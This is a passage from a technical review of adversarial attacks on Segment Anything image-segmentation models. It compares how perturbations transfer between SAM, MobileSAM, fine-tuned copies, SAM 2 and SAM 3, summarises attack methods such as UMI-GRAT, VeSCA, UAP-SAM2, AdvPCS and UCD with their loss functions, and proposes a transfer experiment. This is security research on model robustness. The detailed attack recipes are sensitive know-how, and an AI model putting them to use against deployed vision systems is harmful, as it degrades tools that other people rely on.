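PATA, the attack by Zheng and colleagues, pulls an image's embedding towards that of a second photograph. Distillation similarly pulls MobileSAM's embeddings towards SAM-H's, so PATA might transfer well from MobileSAM to SAM-H. If both models give the second photograph nearly the same embedding, an attacker who targets MobileSAM's embedding of it is also targeting SAM-H's. The decoder that the models share would then turn that embedding into the same wrong masks. Meta didn't train SAM-B's embeddings to agree with SAM-H's, so an attacker using SAM-B can't rely on this match.

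Whether this works depends on how far the two encoders agree on the *perturbed* image. Write $f_M$ for MobileSAM's encoder and $\eta(z)=\|f_M(z)-f_H(z)\|_2$ for the distance between the two embeddings of an image $z$. The triangle inequality gives:

$$\|f_H(x+\delta)-f_H(x)\|_2\ \ge\ \|f_M(x+\delta)-f_M(x)\|_2-\eta(x)-\eta(x+\delta)$$

Suppose the attack moves MobileSAM's embedding by 10 units, and the two encoders' embeddings differ by 1 unit on the clean image. If they also differ by 1 unit on the perturbed image, SAM-H's embedding must move by at least 8 units, and the attack carries over. If they differ by 9 units or more on the perturbed image, the inequality gives no positive lower bound, and SAM-H's embedding may hardly move.

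Distillation makes $\eta$ small on ordinary photographs because those are the training images, but it doesn't limit $\eta$ on perturbed ones. PGD uses only MobileSAM's gradients, so it may well find perturbations that affect MobileSAM but not SAM-H.

Two networks can also have nearly equal outputs but very different gradients. For example, if an image changes by an amount $t$ along one direction, one number in the two embeddings might differ by $0.01\sin(1000t)$. The difference never exceeds 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. This would barely affect a training loss that compares outputs, but it could strongly affect an attack that follows the slope.

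For an attack through the decoder, the chain rule separates what MobileSAM shares with SAM-H from what it doesn't:

$$\nabla_x\mathcal{L}=J_f(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_e\mathcal{L}\big(g(e,P)\big),\qquad e=f(x)$$

The second factor describes how the decoder's output responds to the embedding $e$. The two models share the decoder $g$, so this factor is nearly the same for both if their embeddings are close. The gradients can still differ through the first factor, $J_f$, which contains the encoder's response to each colour value. Both factors differ between SAM-B and SAM-H.

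*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* lists shared architecture and reliance on the same fragile features in the training data among the reasons attacks transfer. MobileSAM was trained on a sample of SAM-H's training images to reproduce SAM-H's features. But its encoder is partly convolutional and has less than 1% as many parameters as SAM-H's, so the two models may have much less architecture in common.

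### Attacks from SAM-B on the smaller models

*Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) reports scores for the reverse direction. Shen, Li and Wang computed T-RA on SAM-B and tested it on several variants with one click per image. The table gives mIoU in percent and includes their earlier SAM-H result for comparison. The last column is the score at 2/255 minus the lowest score in the row.

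| Victim | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | Largest fall from 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileSAM | 72.92 | 52.65 | 57.01 | 58.40 | 20.3 |
| EfficientSAM (S) | 11.80 | 11.50 | 11.62 | 11.38 | 0.4 |
| EfficientSAM (Ti) | 8.06 | 7.92 | 7.75 | 7.13 | 0.9 |
| FastSAM (S) | 40.06 | 35.14 | 25.74 | 21.42 | 18.6 |
| FastSAM (X) | 67.51 | 60.15 | 55.38 | 37.78 | 29.7 |
| HQ-SAM (B) | 51.58 | 21.48 | 2.61 | 0.01 | 51.6 |
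| HQ-SAM (L) | 69.25 | 36.25 | 22.60 | 31.47 | 46.7 |
| HQ-SAM (H) | 71.01 | 42.11 | 29.50 | 37.10 | 41.5 |
| SAM-H | 45.01 | 17.70 | 9.34 | 11.43 | 35.7 |

MobileSAM kept far more of its masks than SAM-H did, scoring 57.01% at 8/255 while SAM-H scored 9.34%. Because the two models share a decoder, their embeddings must have differed substantially on many of the perturbed images, though they are similar for clean photographs. In the notation above, $\eta(x+\delta)$ was probably large. Distillation did not make MobileSAM as vulnerable to these perturbations as SAM-H.

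That supports the more pessimistic expectation for transfer, but only for perturbations made using SAM-B's gradients. If a perturbation fools SAM-H but not MobileSAM, we learn little about perturbations designed to fool MobileSAM, which might exploit features that both models rely on or quirks of the TinyViT encoder.

A larger budget didn't reliably do more damage to MobileSAM. Its score rose from 52.65% at 4/255 to 58.40% at 16/255. With 200 clicks, the standard error of each score could be as high as 3.5 points, so this rise may be due to chance. But the scores of SAM-H and the two larger HQ-SAM models also rose somewhat at 16/255, so T-RA may become more specific to SAM-B at larger budgets.

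For SAM-B and SAM-H, Shen, Li and Wang compared each attacked mask with the same model's clean mask, but they don't say whether they did this for the other variants. If they compared MobileSAM with one of the original SAM models instead, its 72.92% at 2/255 could mean no damage, because MobileSAM and SAM-H agree only about that much on clean images. Either way, MobileSAM appears more resistant than SAM-H.

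#### HQ-SAM

HQ-SAM (B) has the same encoder design as the source model, and its score fell to 2.61% at 8/255 and almost to zero at 16/255. This is close to a white-box result, as in the DarkLLM tests.

HQ-SAM (L) and HQ-SAM (H) were more robust than the original SAM models of the same size, SAM-L and SAM-H, scoring 18 to 26 points higher wherever both have a score. Since the encoders have the same design, the difference probably comes from how HQ-SAM produces its masks. If so, both the decoder and the encoder affect transfer, and MobileSAM's use of SAM-H's decoder could help an attacker.

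Zhou and colleagues also tested how well DarkSAM attacks transfer between SAM, HQ-SAM and PerSAM, using each as the source, and report strong transfer. All three models used a ViT-B encoder in these tests, so the results don't show whether DarkSAM can transfer between encoder designs. This comparison did not include MobileSAM.

### Low scores on EfficientSAM and FastSAM

EfficientSAM (S) has one of the lowest scores in the table at 2/255, but increasing the budget eightfold lowered the score by less than half a point. The low score at 2/255 may therefore overstate how effective the attack is. EfficientSAM (Ti) followed the same pattern, with scores of about 8%.

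The explanation seems unlikely to be that two colour levels are enough to ruin EfficientSAM's masks, so that a stronger attack can do no further damage. At the same budget, HQ-SAM (B) kept an mIoU of more than 50%, although its encoder has the same design as that of SAM-B, the source model. If two levels were enough, a perturbation from SAM-B would have to do much more harm to EfficientSAM's different encoder than to HQ-SAM's closely related one.

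More probably, something other than the perturbation causes most of the low score. The reference masks may have come from another model, or the test may have passed images or clicks to EfficientSAM in the wrong format. EfficientSAM may also be unusually sensitive to any noise. Its scores on clean images and on images with random noise would distinguish these explanations, but the comparison includes neither. Without them, these two rows are poor evidence that T-RA transfers to EfficientSAM.

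FastSAM's scores fall steadily as the perturbation budget grows, by about 19 points for the small version (S) and 30 for the large one (X). The perturbation therefore causes some of the damage, although increasingly strong random noise could have part of the same effect. The larger version kept much more of its masks at every budget.

FastSAM also scored low in the UAD tests by Lu and colleagues, again without a clean score, but Zhang, Han and colleagues provide a useful comparison. They gave FastSAM and MobileSAM one click on an object and one on the background, without any attack, and compared the results with the original SAM's masks:

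| Distance between the two clicks | FastSAM | MobileSAM |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 200 | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.74 |
| 400 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.41 | 0.73 |

In Lu and colleagues' main comparison, FastSAM scored between 28.83% and 38.13% under the seven attacks, which is within the range it reached here on clean images. Their reference masks also came from a version of SAM, so FastSAM might have scored only about 40% in their test before any attack.

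The prompts were different, so this cannot replace the missing clean score. Lu and colleagues used boxes and random points, while the background click in the other test seems to have caused FastSAM particular trouble. The spread between the attacks still gives a rough lower limit on the damage from UAD. If the weakest attack, which left 38.13%, did no harm, UAD removed about 9 points, and if the clean score was higher, UAD removed more. FastSAM may be fragile because it learned from little data, as Lu and colleagues suggest, but a low clean score could explain much of the result.

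### MobileSAM under attacks on its own weights

MobileSAM resists T-RA, but DarkSAM shows that it is not a robust model. Zhou and colleagues ran their universal attack on MobileSAM with a budget of 10/255 and the settings of their main experiment, in which they apparently computed the perturbations separately on each model. The attacked scores below are mIoU in percent, averaged over perturbations trained on each of the four datasets.

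| Dataset | Points, clean | Points, attacked | Boxes, clean | Boxes, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 63.77 | 4.43 | 72.69 | 8.52 |
| COCO | 63.08 | 8.77 | 79.15 | 18.91 |
| Cityscapes | 51.13 | 0.15 | 64.30 | 1.08 |
| SA-1B | 76.82 | 11.55 | 89.14 | 16.48 |

These results are close to those for SAM-B. An attacker who uses MobileSAM's gradients can easily destroy its masks, and box prompts again keep a little more of the score than points do. When Zhou and colleagues trained each perturbation on five points and five boxes per image, the score fell to less than 1% with points and about 1% to 4% with boxes.

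The training photographs mattered more for MobileSAM than for SAM-B. After a perturbation trained on Cityscapes street scenes, MobileSAM still scored 41.47% on SA-1B with point prompts and 48.74% with box prompts, compared with 22.11% and 16.10% for SAM-B. A perturbation trained on SA-1B reduced both models to almost zero on SA-1B with point prompts. An attacker computing a universal perturbation on MobileSAM would probably do better with varied photographs, but one unusual dataset is weak evidence for a general rule.

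MobileSAM's gradients are strong enough to produce a damaging attack, but it is unclear whether that attack would also damage a larger model. DarkLLM is the closest test. It used MobileSAM and SAM-B together as sources and did considerable damage to SAM-H. That result doesn't show how much MobileSAM contributed, and SAM-B may have caused most of the damage.

### An experiment to settle the question

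The necessary test needs no new attack and only modest hardware, since SAM-H would have to segment the perturbed images but not supply gradients. A suitable design would be:

| Part of the test | Choice |
|---|---|
| Source models | MobileSAM and SAM-B |
| Victim models | MobileSAM, SAM-B, SAM-L, SAM-H and SAM 2 |
| Attacks | PATA on the embedding and T-RA through the decoder |
| Budgets | 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, saved as whole-number colour values |
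| Prompts | One central point and one tight box for each object |
| Images | 1,000 photographs with human annotations, one object in each |
| Reference masks | The annotation and the victim's own clean mask, reported separately |
| Controls | The clean image, and the image with every colour value randomly raised or lowered by the full budget |

Human annotations are preferable to those in SA-1B because they don't favour models that resemble SAM. With 1,000 objects, the standard error of each mean would be at most 1.6 points. PATA should count here as an attack that ruins masks, so a lower score means more damage.

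The most useful number for each pair of models is the loss beyond random noise. Write $L(M\to H)$ for that loss when the source is MobileSAM and the victim is SAM-H, with $B$ and $L$ standing for SAM-B and SAM-L inside the parentheses. Comparing $L(M\to H)$ with $L(B\to H)$ answers the attacker's practical question of which source to use against SAM-H. To find out whether distillation itself helps, researchers should also compare SAM-H with a victim that MobileSAM did not learn from:

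$$D=\big[L(M\to H)-L(M\to L)\big]-\big[L(B\to H)-L(B\to L)\big]$$

Suppose MobileSAM's perturbations lower SAM-H's score by 30 points and SAM-L's by 22, while SAM-B's perturbations lower SAM-H's score by 25 and SAM-L's by 27. Then $D=8-(-2)=10$ points. MobileSAM's perturbations would do extra damage to SAM-H, the model it imitates, even after allowing for the two victims' different robustness. A value near zero would suggest that matched embeddings and a shared decoder give the attacker no advantage.

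Testing a third source model would separate the effect of distillation from that of the encoder's design. Zhang, Han and colleagues distilled SAM-H into a ViT-B encoder using about 11,000 images, and its masks had an mIoU of 0.75 with SAM-H's. This encoder has SAM-B's architecture but was trained by distillation, like MobileSAM's. If attacks made on it transferred to SAM-H better than attacks made on SAM-B, the likely reason would be that it was trained to match SAM-H's embeddings. If attacks made on MobileSAM transferred less well than those made on this larger encoder, the likely cause would be MobileSAM's TinyViT design or its small size. *RepViT-SAM*, which learned from SAM-H with the same loss but uses a different small encoder, could help show which.

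Researchers should run the comparison once with equal numbers of steps, to see which model's gradients transfer better, and once with equal computing time. The second is the fairer test of MobileSAM's value to an attacker, because a source that does slightly less damage per step may still do more in total if it allows many more steps.

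## Fine-tuned models, SAM 2 and SAM 3

A perturbation computed on MobileSAM would have to work on an encoder of a different design. Attackers often have an easier task, because many developers build specialized tools by fine-tuning SAM, training Meta's released weights further on their own images. The fine-tuned copy keeps SAM's encoder design and usually most of its weights. SAM 3.1 likewise keeps the design of SAM 3. But SAM 2 and SAM 3 each introduced a new type of image encoder, so a perturbation computed on SAM has to work on a different design to damage either of them.

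Perturbations carry over well to fine-tuned copies and from SAM 3 to SAM 3.1. Transfer between different model designs is much less clear. Several papers test attacks designed for SAM on the later models, but usually by recomputing the perturbation on the new model, which tests the attack method rather than transfer.

### How fine-tuning changes the gradient

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, a NeurIPS 2024 paper, introduced UMI-GRAT, an attack on models fine-tuned from SAM. The attacker has the public SAM and the image he wants to alter, but doesn't know the victim model's task, weights or training data. The victim models were one that outlines organs in CT scans, one that finds shadows, and one that finds camouflaged objects.

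The developers of these models retrained the mask decoder from scratch but changed the encoder only lightly. The CT model uses SAM-B's encoder with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. The other two use SAM-H's encoder with adapters, which are small extra layers. UMI-GRAT therefore attacks the encoder, since it remains close to the original SAM's.

Even light fine-tuning changes the gradient. If the encoder is a sequence of $m$ layers, the chain rule multiplies their responses together:

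$$\text{SAM: }\ \prod_{i=1}^{m}J_i\qquad\qquad\text{fine-tuned copy: }\ \prod_{i=1}^{m}(J_i+H_i)$$

Here $J_i$ is the response of layer $i$ to its input, and $H_i$ is the change from fine-tuning. For example, if the original model has two layers with slopes of 2 and 3, the attacker computes a product of 6 and raises the colour value. If fine-tuning changed the first slope to −0.5, the fine-tuned model's product is −1.5, so the attacker should have lowered the value. PGD uses only the sign of the product, so it takes a full step in the wrong direction.

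UMI-GRAT simulates such changes by adding noise to its loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GR}}=\Big\|\Delta_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\xi_i\,\Delta_i\Big\|$$

Each $\Delta_i$ is the change the perturbation causes in the output of layer $i$, and $\xi_i$ is random noise. The attacker maximizes this loss, so the perturbation depends less on the exact gradient of the original encoder.

The attack also starts from a universal perturbation, which the attacker learns in advance from 20,000 photographs. This perturbation has to damage most images without being adapted to them, and become much more damaging after a few steps on a new image. For each training photograph, the method updates two copies of the perturbation, one towards each goal, and averages them. To attack a new image, it adapts the universal perturbation in one step and then takes ten steps with the noisy loss, within a budget of 10/255.

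The three tasks use different measures. The CT test uses the Dice score, which is twice the area where two masks overlap, divided by the sum of their areas. The shadow test uses an error rate, so a higher number means more damage. The camouflaged-object test uses a structure score, which falls as the output differs more from the annotation.

| Attack | Organs, Dice (%) | Shadows, error rate | Camouflage (COD10K), structure score |
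|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 |
| MI-FGSM (repeated FGSM with momentum) | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 25.7 | 5.20 | 0.414 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 4.40 | 0.366 |
| UMI-GRAT | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 |

Fine-tuning gave little protection even against the older attacks. MI-FGSM halved the organ segmentation score and damaged the camouflage model nearly as much as UMI-GRAT did. The camouflage model's images are ordinary photographs, much like the ones Meta used to train SAM, and MI-FGSM moved the fine-tuned model's embedding of them about as far as SAM's own. It moved the fine-tuned models' embeddings much less on CT scans and shadows, the tasks where UMI-GRAT made a large difference.

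Most of the improvement on CT scans came from the noisy loss. MI-FGSM reduced the Dice score to 6.34% with the noisy loss alone and to 37.54% with the universal start alone. On shadows, the two worked best together, with an error rate of 12.46, compared with 8.07 for the loss alone and 4.72 for the start alone. The CT result is unlikely to be due to chance, because in five repeated runs on a subset of the images, UMI-GRAT reduced the Dice score to an average of 2.01%, compared with 27.19% for the best older attack.

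The same paper tested transfer between the three original sizes of SAM, with 500 images from SA-1B and SAM's automatic mode. The scores are mIoU in percent, and there are no clean scores for comparison:

| Source and attack | SAM-B | SAM-L | SAM-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM-B, MI-FGSM | 5.23 | 24.12 | 34.96 |
| SAM-B, UMI-GRAT | 2.21 | 9.27 | 15.41 |
| SAM-L, MI-FGSM | 21.11 | 4.03 | 25.10 |
| SAM-L, UMI-GRAT | 23.05 | 2.40 | 28.67 |
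| SAM-H, MI-FGSM | 29.35 | 24.71 | 6.51 |
| SAM-H, UMI-GRAT | 25.26 | 18.12 | 2.25 |

With UMI-GRAT, the best source for attacking SAM-H was SAM-B, but with MI-FGSM it was SAM-L, so a small source isn't better in general. The 15.41% for SAM-B may also overstate how well UMI-GRAT transfers, because the paper describes learning the universal start on SAM-H's encoder. If every source used that start, SAM-H's own gradients helped to make the perturbation that later damaged it. The start can't fully explain SAM-B's result, though, since UMI-GRAT did slightly worse than MI-FGSM when the source was SAM-L.

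### Searching a region instead of a point

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (ICCV 2025) presents VeSCA, an attack that looks for a region of harmful perturbations instead of a single one. The set of perturbations that harm SAM only partly overlaps with the set that harm a fine-tuned copy, so a single perturbation near the edge of SAM's set may not harm the copy. A large region of perturbations that all harm SAM should contain more that also harm the copy.

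The region is a simplex, the general name for shapes such as a triangle or a tetrahedron. Each of its four corners $v_1,\dots,v_4$ is a perturbed version of the image, and every other point is a weighted average of the corners. The attacker looks for the simplex $S$ that maximizes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\in S}\,\big\|f(z)-f(x)\big\|_1+\lambda\log V(S),\qquad z=\sum_{k=1}^{4}\omega_k v_k$$

The weights $\omega_k$ are positive and add up to 1. The first term is the average distance between the clean embedding and the embeddings of random points in the simplex. The second term rewards a larger volume $V$, because without it all four corners could converge to the same image. Any weighted average of the corners stays within the budget. For example, if the corners change a colour value by 10, −10, 4 and 0 levels and the weights are 0.4, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2, the average changes it by 4.2 levels.

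VeSCA builds four simplices and draws the final image at random from them. It finds the first corner of the first simplex by pushing the embedding away from the clean image and towards the average of 40 photographs from SA-1B. The other three simplices start from copies of this corner with the patches rotated and rearranged.

Besides the shadow and camouflage models, the tests also covered SAM-Road, which extracts road networks from satellite images, and Grounded SAM, which segments objects that the user names. The perturbation budget was again 10/255.

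| Attack | Shadows, error rate | Camouflage (CAMO), structure score | Roads, recall (%) | Named objects, mask AP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.01 | 0.847 | 67.9 | 51.3 |
| Attack-SAM | 1.43 | 0.658 | 47.1 | 46.4 |
| MI-FGSM | 3.01 | 0.372 | 34.1 | 42.1 |
| UMI-GRAT | 11.96 | 0.335 | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| VeSCA | 13.23 | 0.316 | 20.0 | 28.9 |

Recall is the share of the roads that the model finds, and higher mask AP means better masks. VeSCA did the most damage on every task, but its lead over UMI-GRAT was small. The 12.7% improvement the paper claims is for road recall, where the difference was 2.9 percentage points. Attack-SAM was the weakest attack throughout, which is to be expected since it works through SAM's decoder and the attacked models have a different one.

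VeSCA also uses more computation than UMI-GRAT. It takes 130 steps, ten for each of its thirteen corners, while UMI-GRAT takes ten but has to learn its universal start beforehand. The search may contribute less than the starting point. On shadows, the pull towards the 40 photographs nearly doubled the error rate, and replacing it with UMI-GRAT's universal perturbation worked almost as well, giving an error rate of 10.8. Every version in this comparison used simplices, so it doesn't show how well a single perturbation with the same start would have done.

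### SAM 2's memory

SAM 2 follows an object through a video by storing the user's prompt, usually given on the first frame, in a memory bank with features from earlier frames. For each new frame, an attention module combines the current image features with this memory before the mask decoder predicts the mask. If an attacker distorts one frame, the decoder therefore still has good information from the others.

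*Vanish into Thin Air*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, tested attacks designed for SAM on SAM 2. With perturbations limited to 10/255 on two video datasets, DarkSAM removed 98% of SAM's score but only 22% of SAM 2's. A perturbation made for a video's first frame and added to all the later ones had little effect, even at 32/255. Adding noise to one frame in the middle of a video also had little effect, but disturbing the earlier frames in the memory visibly damaged the current frame's mask. When every frame carried the same universal perturbation, the features of successive frames became less and less alike, which the paper calls an avalanche effect.

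These are mostly example videos, and memory can't be the whole explanation. The paper also recomputed the older attacks on SAM 2's smallest model and tested them both on videos and on single frames, where the model has no earlier frames to draw on. Averaged over three datasets, the mIoU in percent was:

| Attack computed on SAM 2 | Video | Single images |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 63.2 | 61.2 |
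| S-RA | 59.2 | 56.3 |
| DarkSAM | 58.8 | 60.6 |
| UAD | 52.2 | 56.6 |
| UAPGD, a general universal attack | 49.0 | 55.4 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.7 | 42.0 |

SAM 2's clean scores averaged more than 76%. The attacks designed for SAM were about as weak on single images as on video, so SAM 2's encoder or its training probably also makes it harder to attack. A faulty copy of DarkSAM probably doesn't explain the weak results, because several researchers worked on both DarkSAM and UAP-SAM2.

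### UAP-SAM2

UAP-SAM2 is the paper's own attack, a universal perturbation for any video and any prompt. During training, it divides each frame into 256 regions and places one random prompt in each, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on a few particular clicks. In tests with 8 to 512 regions, 256 worked best.

The loss has one part for the current frame and one for the sequence. Within a frame, it pushes object pixels towards the background with binary cross-entropy. It also pushes the frame's features away from the average features of several altered copies of the clean frame, and towards those of frames from other videos. Across frames, the attacker minimizes the similarity between the embeddings of successive perturbed frames $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_{i+1}$:

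$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\cos\big(f(\tilde{x}_i),f(\tilde{x}_{i+1})\big)$$

Successive video frames usually look alike, and the attack adds the same perturbation to each. The perturbation therefore has to magnify the small differences between frames to make their embeddings differ. The memory then holds features that no longer match the frame SAM 2 is segmenting.

The paper made perturbations with points and with boxes but tested all of them with points. The results therefore don't show how well SAM 2 does when the user draws a box. These are the average mIoU scores at 10/255, in percent:

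| Victim | Video, made with points | Video, made with boxes | Images, made with points | Images, made with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 2, tiny | 37.72 | 47.78 | 42.04 | 52.74 |
| SAM 2, small | 38.05 | 33.68 | 42.59 | 34.93 |
| SAM 2.1, tiny | 49.00 | 46.40 | 39.17 | 46.74 |

Neither type of prompt was consistently better for making the perturbation. The score fell most on DAVIS, by 45.79. That figure must be in percentage points, because adding it to the attacked average gives a clean score of 90.9%, which matches the clean score from the paper's figures for a version computed separately for each frame.

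UAP-SAM2 is much weaker than DarkSAM was on the original SAM, where scores with point prompts often fell below 10%. One possible reason is that UAP-SAM2's sequence loss acts only on the encoder's output, not on the stored memory.

### The presence score in SAM 3

SAM 3 accepts a short noun phrase such as "striped cat" and returns a mask for every matching object. A detector proposes candidates, and a tracker with a SAM 2-style memory follows them through a video. Carion and colleagues separated two jobs within the detector, because deciding whether a striped cat is present at all requires context from the whole image, while finding its outline is a local task. One learned token predicts whether the concept is present, and each candidate only has to find a matching object. The final score of candidate $i$ is the product of two probabilities:

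$$s_i=\sigma(\ell_i)\,\sigma(p)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the candidate's own output, $p$ is the presence output for the phrase, and $\sigma$ converts an output to a probability. Suppose a photograph shows ten dogs, and the candidate for each has a probability of 0.9. With a presence probability of 0.95, each candidate scores 0.86. If a perturbation lowers the presence probability to 0.5, every score drops to 0.45, and a threshold of 0.5 removes all ten masks, even if their outlines are still perfect.

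Accuracy on this task depends on both finding the right number of objects and drawing good masks, so researchers often report average precision (AP) instead of mIoU. An evaluator ranks the predicted masks by score and counts one as correct if its IoU with an annotated object reaches a threshold. Lowering the score cut-off finds more of the objects but usually admits more wrong masks, and AP summarizes precision over the full range of cut-offs. COCO-style mask AP, the usual version, averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. A mask with an IoU of 0.49 therefore adds nothing to mask AP, although it adds 0.49 to the sum that is averaged to give mIoU.

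SAM 3's own measure, cgF1, also tests whether the model recognizes that a concept is absent:

$$\mathrm{cgF1}=100\times\mathrm{F1}\times\mathrm{MCC}$$

F1 covers the phrases that apply to the image. If SAM 3 correctly finds six of ten dogs and marks two other things as dogs, F1 at one IoU threshold is 2 × 6 / (2 × 6 + 2 + 4), or 0.67. The measure averages F1 over several thresholds. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, is 1 if the model always distinguishes present from absent concepts and 0 if it does no better than chance. In the dog example, an MCC of 0.8 would give a cgF1 of 53. Researchers can't compute cgF1 on datasets that have no phrases for absent objects.

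### AdvPCS with points, boxes and text

AdvPCS (Zhou et al., September 2026) is a universal perturbation that attacks SAM 3's detector through all three kinds of prompt. It pushes the presence output and the candidates' outputs towards −4.6, a probability of 1%. The loss term for the candidates gives boxes five times the weight of the other prompts because boxes were the hardest to attack. Another term keeps the probabilities similar across the three kinds of prompt, to prevent the perturbation from working on only one. For video, AdvPCS also makes the memory change between frames differently than it would on the clean video.

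To find the hardest prompts of each kind, it compares paraphrases of the phrase, three click positions and several box sizes, and keeps whichever gets the strongest response from the detector.

Zhou and colleagues trained their attack on SA-Co, the dataset released with SAM 3, with a perturbation budget of 10/255. They tested it on SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3, a small model distilled from the SAM family. They used text prompts on SA-Co, and point and box prompts on three other datasets. The table gives mIoU on single images, in percent, before and after the attack. The point and box results are averages over the three datasets.

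| Victim | Points | Boxes | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM 3 | 73.8 → 0.4 | 87.6 → 5.4 | 87.5 → 0.1 |
| SAM 3.1 | 46.3 → 1.6 | 85.0 → 15.5 | 72.7 → 0.6 |
| EfficientSAM3 | 49.1 → 34.4 | 67.2 → 55.7 | 75.1 → 11.2 |

With text prompts, the average for the three models fell from 78.42% to 3.96%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that text is the most vulnerable prompt, perhaps because it relies more on the meaning of the image. But they tested text prompts on the dataset used to train the perturbation, and the other prompts on datasets it wasn't trained on. A fair comparison would test all three types of prompt on the same images.

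On single images, the models kept more of their score under attack when prompted with boxes than with points, as the original SAM had. In video, the difference was much larger for SAM 3, which kept 35.3% of its score with boxes and 7.5% with points. SAM 3.1 kept 52.4% with boxes. Adding more points helped only a little. With five points instead of one, SAM 3's video score under attack rose to 19.7%.

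EfficientSAM3's score fell by only about 11 points with box prompts on single images, whereas MobileSAM's scores collapsed under DarkSAM with both point and box prompts. A small distilled encoder is therefore not always easy to damage.

### UCD and the weight of the presence score

*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* appeared a month before AdvPCS. Its attack, UCD, uses text prompts and a budget of 8/255. The loss lowers the ten highest final scores, shrinks the best masks, reduces their overlap with the clean masks, and pushes the image features away from their clean values. The paper trained the perturbation on 100 images with up to four phrases each, and tested it on five datasets:

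| Dataset | Mask AP, SAM 3 | Mask AP, SAM 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SA-Co Gold | 65.7 → 18.7 | 59.9 → 14.4 |
| LVIS | 64.0 → 30.5 | 51.1 → 22.2 |
| RefCOCO | 57.3 → 13.8 | 32.9 → 11.2 |
| PhraseCut | 34.3 → 9.4 | 26.1 → 7.4 |
| OpenImages | 75.9 → 21.2 | 58.8 → 13.1 |
| Average | 59.4 → 18.7 | 45.8 → 13.7 |

Only SA-Co Gold and LVIS include phrases for absent objects. On these two, average cgF1 fell from 50.3 to 20.5 for SAM 3 and from 51.7 to 20.2 for SAM 3.1.

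The paper's own tests suggest that the presence score, which it presents as a new weakness, plays a smaller role than that implies. Attacking only the presence score left a mask AP of 57.3, almost the clean value. Attacking only the candidates' own scores left 37.5, and the full attack on the product of the two scores left 18.7. The presence-only attack may be weak because $\sigma$ is nearly flat when the model is confident. At a presence probability of 0.99 its slope is only 0.01, so the gradient stays small until something else lowers the model's confidence.

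Removing the image-feature term from UCD's loss weakened the attack more than removing any other part. UMI-GRAT, adapted as a universal perturbation, reduced mask AP to 21.8, just 3 points above UCD's result, although UMI-GRAT's designers had never worked with a presence score. The image features that all prompts share seem to be the main weak point, as they were in the original SAM.

### Opposite results for the same older attacks

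Both papers recomputed older attacks on SAM 3, and they reached very different conclusions. Zhou and colleagues report average mIoU over all their datasets and prompts:

| Attack computed on SAM 3 | Video | Images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.74 | 81.65 |
| S-RA | 40.02 | 23.01 |
| UAD | 32.31 | 27.15 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 29.83 | 11.58 |
| AdvPCS | 18.33 | 2.49 |

UAP-SAM2 lowered the score for text prompts in video to 1.18%. In the UCD test, however, it lowered mask AP only from 59.4 to 56.8, and S-RA lowered it only to 58.5.

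The amount of training is a likely reason. For images, Zhou and colleagues trained for 15 rounds on 1,500 frames, one at a time, which is 22,500 updates if each frame gets one update per round. The UCD comparison gave every attack only 200 updates, two on each of 100 images. The perturbation budgets also differed. UCD itself left a mask AP of 56.7 at 4/255 but 18.7 at 8/255, so some of the older attacks may have needed 10/255. The comparison shows that UCD works well with little training, but it doesn't show that the older methods fail on SAM 3.

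### From SAM 3 to SAM 3.1

The UCD scores for SAM 3.1 come from applying the perturbation trained on SAM 3 unchanged. SAM 3 lost 68% of its mask AP and SAM 3.1 lost 70%, so the attack transferred without weakening. By contrast, in almost every test of the original models, perturbations from SAM-B did far less damage to SAM-H than to SAM-B.

This is probably because the two releases have very similar encoders and detectors, which are the parts that UCD attacks. The model card for Meta's *SAM 3.1* describes the addition as a shared memory for several objects. SAM 3 needed a separate pass for each object in a video, and Meta says that SAM 3.1 processes all tracked objects together. This change mainly affects tracking. The encoders and detectors may not be identical, however, since SAM 3.1's clean score on RefCOCO was 24 points lower than SAM 3's.

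UCD also had some effect on video frames it didn't alter. Perturbing only the first frame of a 15-frame clip lowered SAM 3's mask AP on the remaining frames by 4 points. Perturbing the first 14 frames lowered it on the last frame by 10.4 points, from 53.9 to 43.6. SAM 3's detector searches every frame again for the named object, which probably helps the model recover once the perturbation stops.

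### Little evidence across designs

Zhou and colleagues also tested AdvPCS with text prompts, using SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3 each as both source and victim. They report that perturbations made on one model also lowered the scores of the others, and call the transfer notable. This test is the closest available counterpart to the missing MobileSAM test because it pairs a small distilled model with the large model it learned from, but it covers only SAM 3 and its relatives. Zhou and colleagues warn that AdvPCS may not work on SAM or SAM 2, which don't predict whether a concept is present.

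An owner who protected a picture in 2024 with a perturbation made on SAM-B can't tell from the retests on SAM 2 and SAM 3 whether it still works against SAM 3, because those retests gave the attacker the new model's gradients. A test of this would have to add the old SAM-B perturbations, unchanged, to the same images, and compare how well SAM 2 and SAM 3 segment them with how well they segment those images under random noise of the same strength.

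## What reduces the damage

Anyone who runs SAM on other people's images can try to limit the damage by changing the model's weights or by processing each image before segmenting it. Researchers have tried both, but mostly against perturbations computed without the defence in place, and such tests can make a weak defence look strong.

### An attacker who knows the defence

Write $f'$ for the defended model and $\delta_{\text{old}}$ for a perturbation computed on the ordinary SAM. For any image $x$, prompt $P$ and reference mask $R$:

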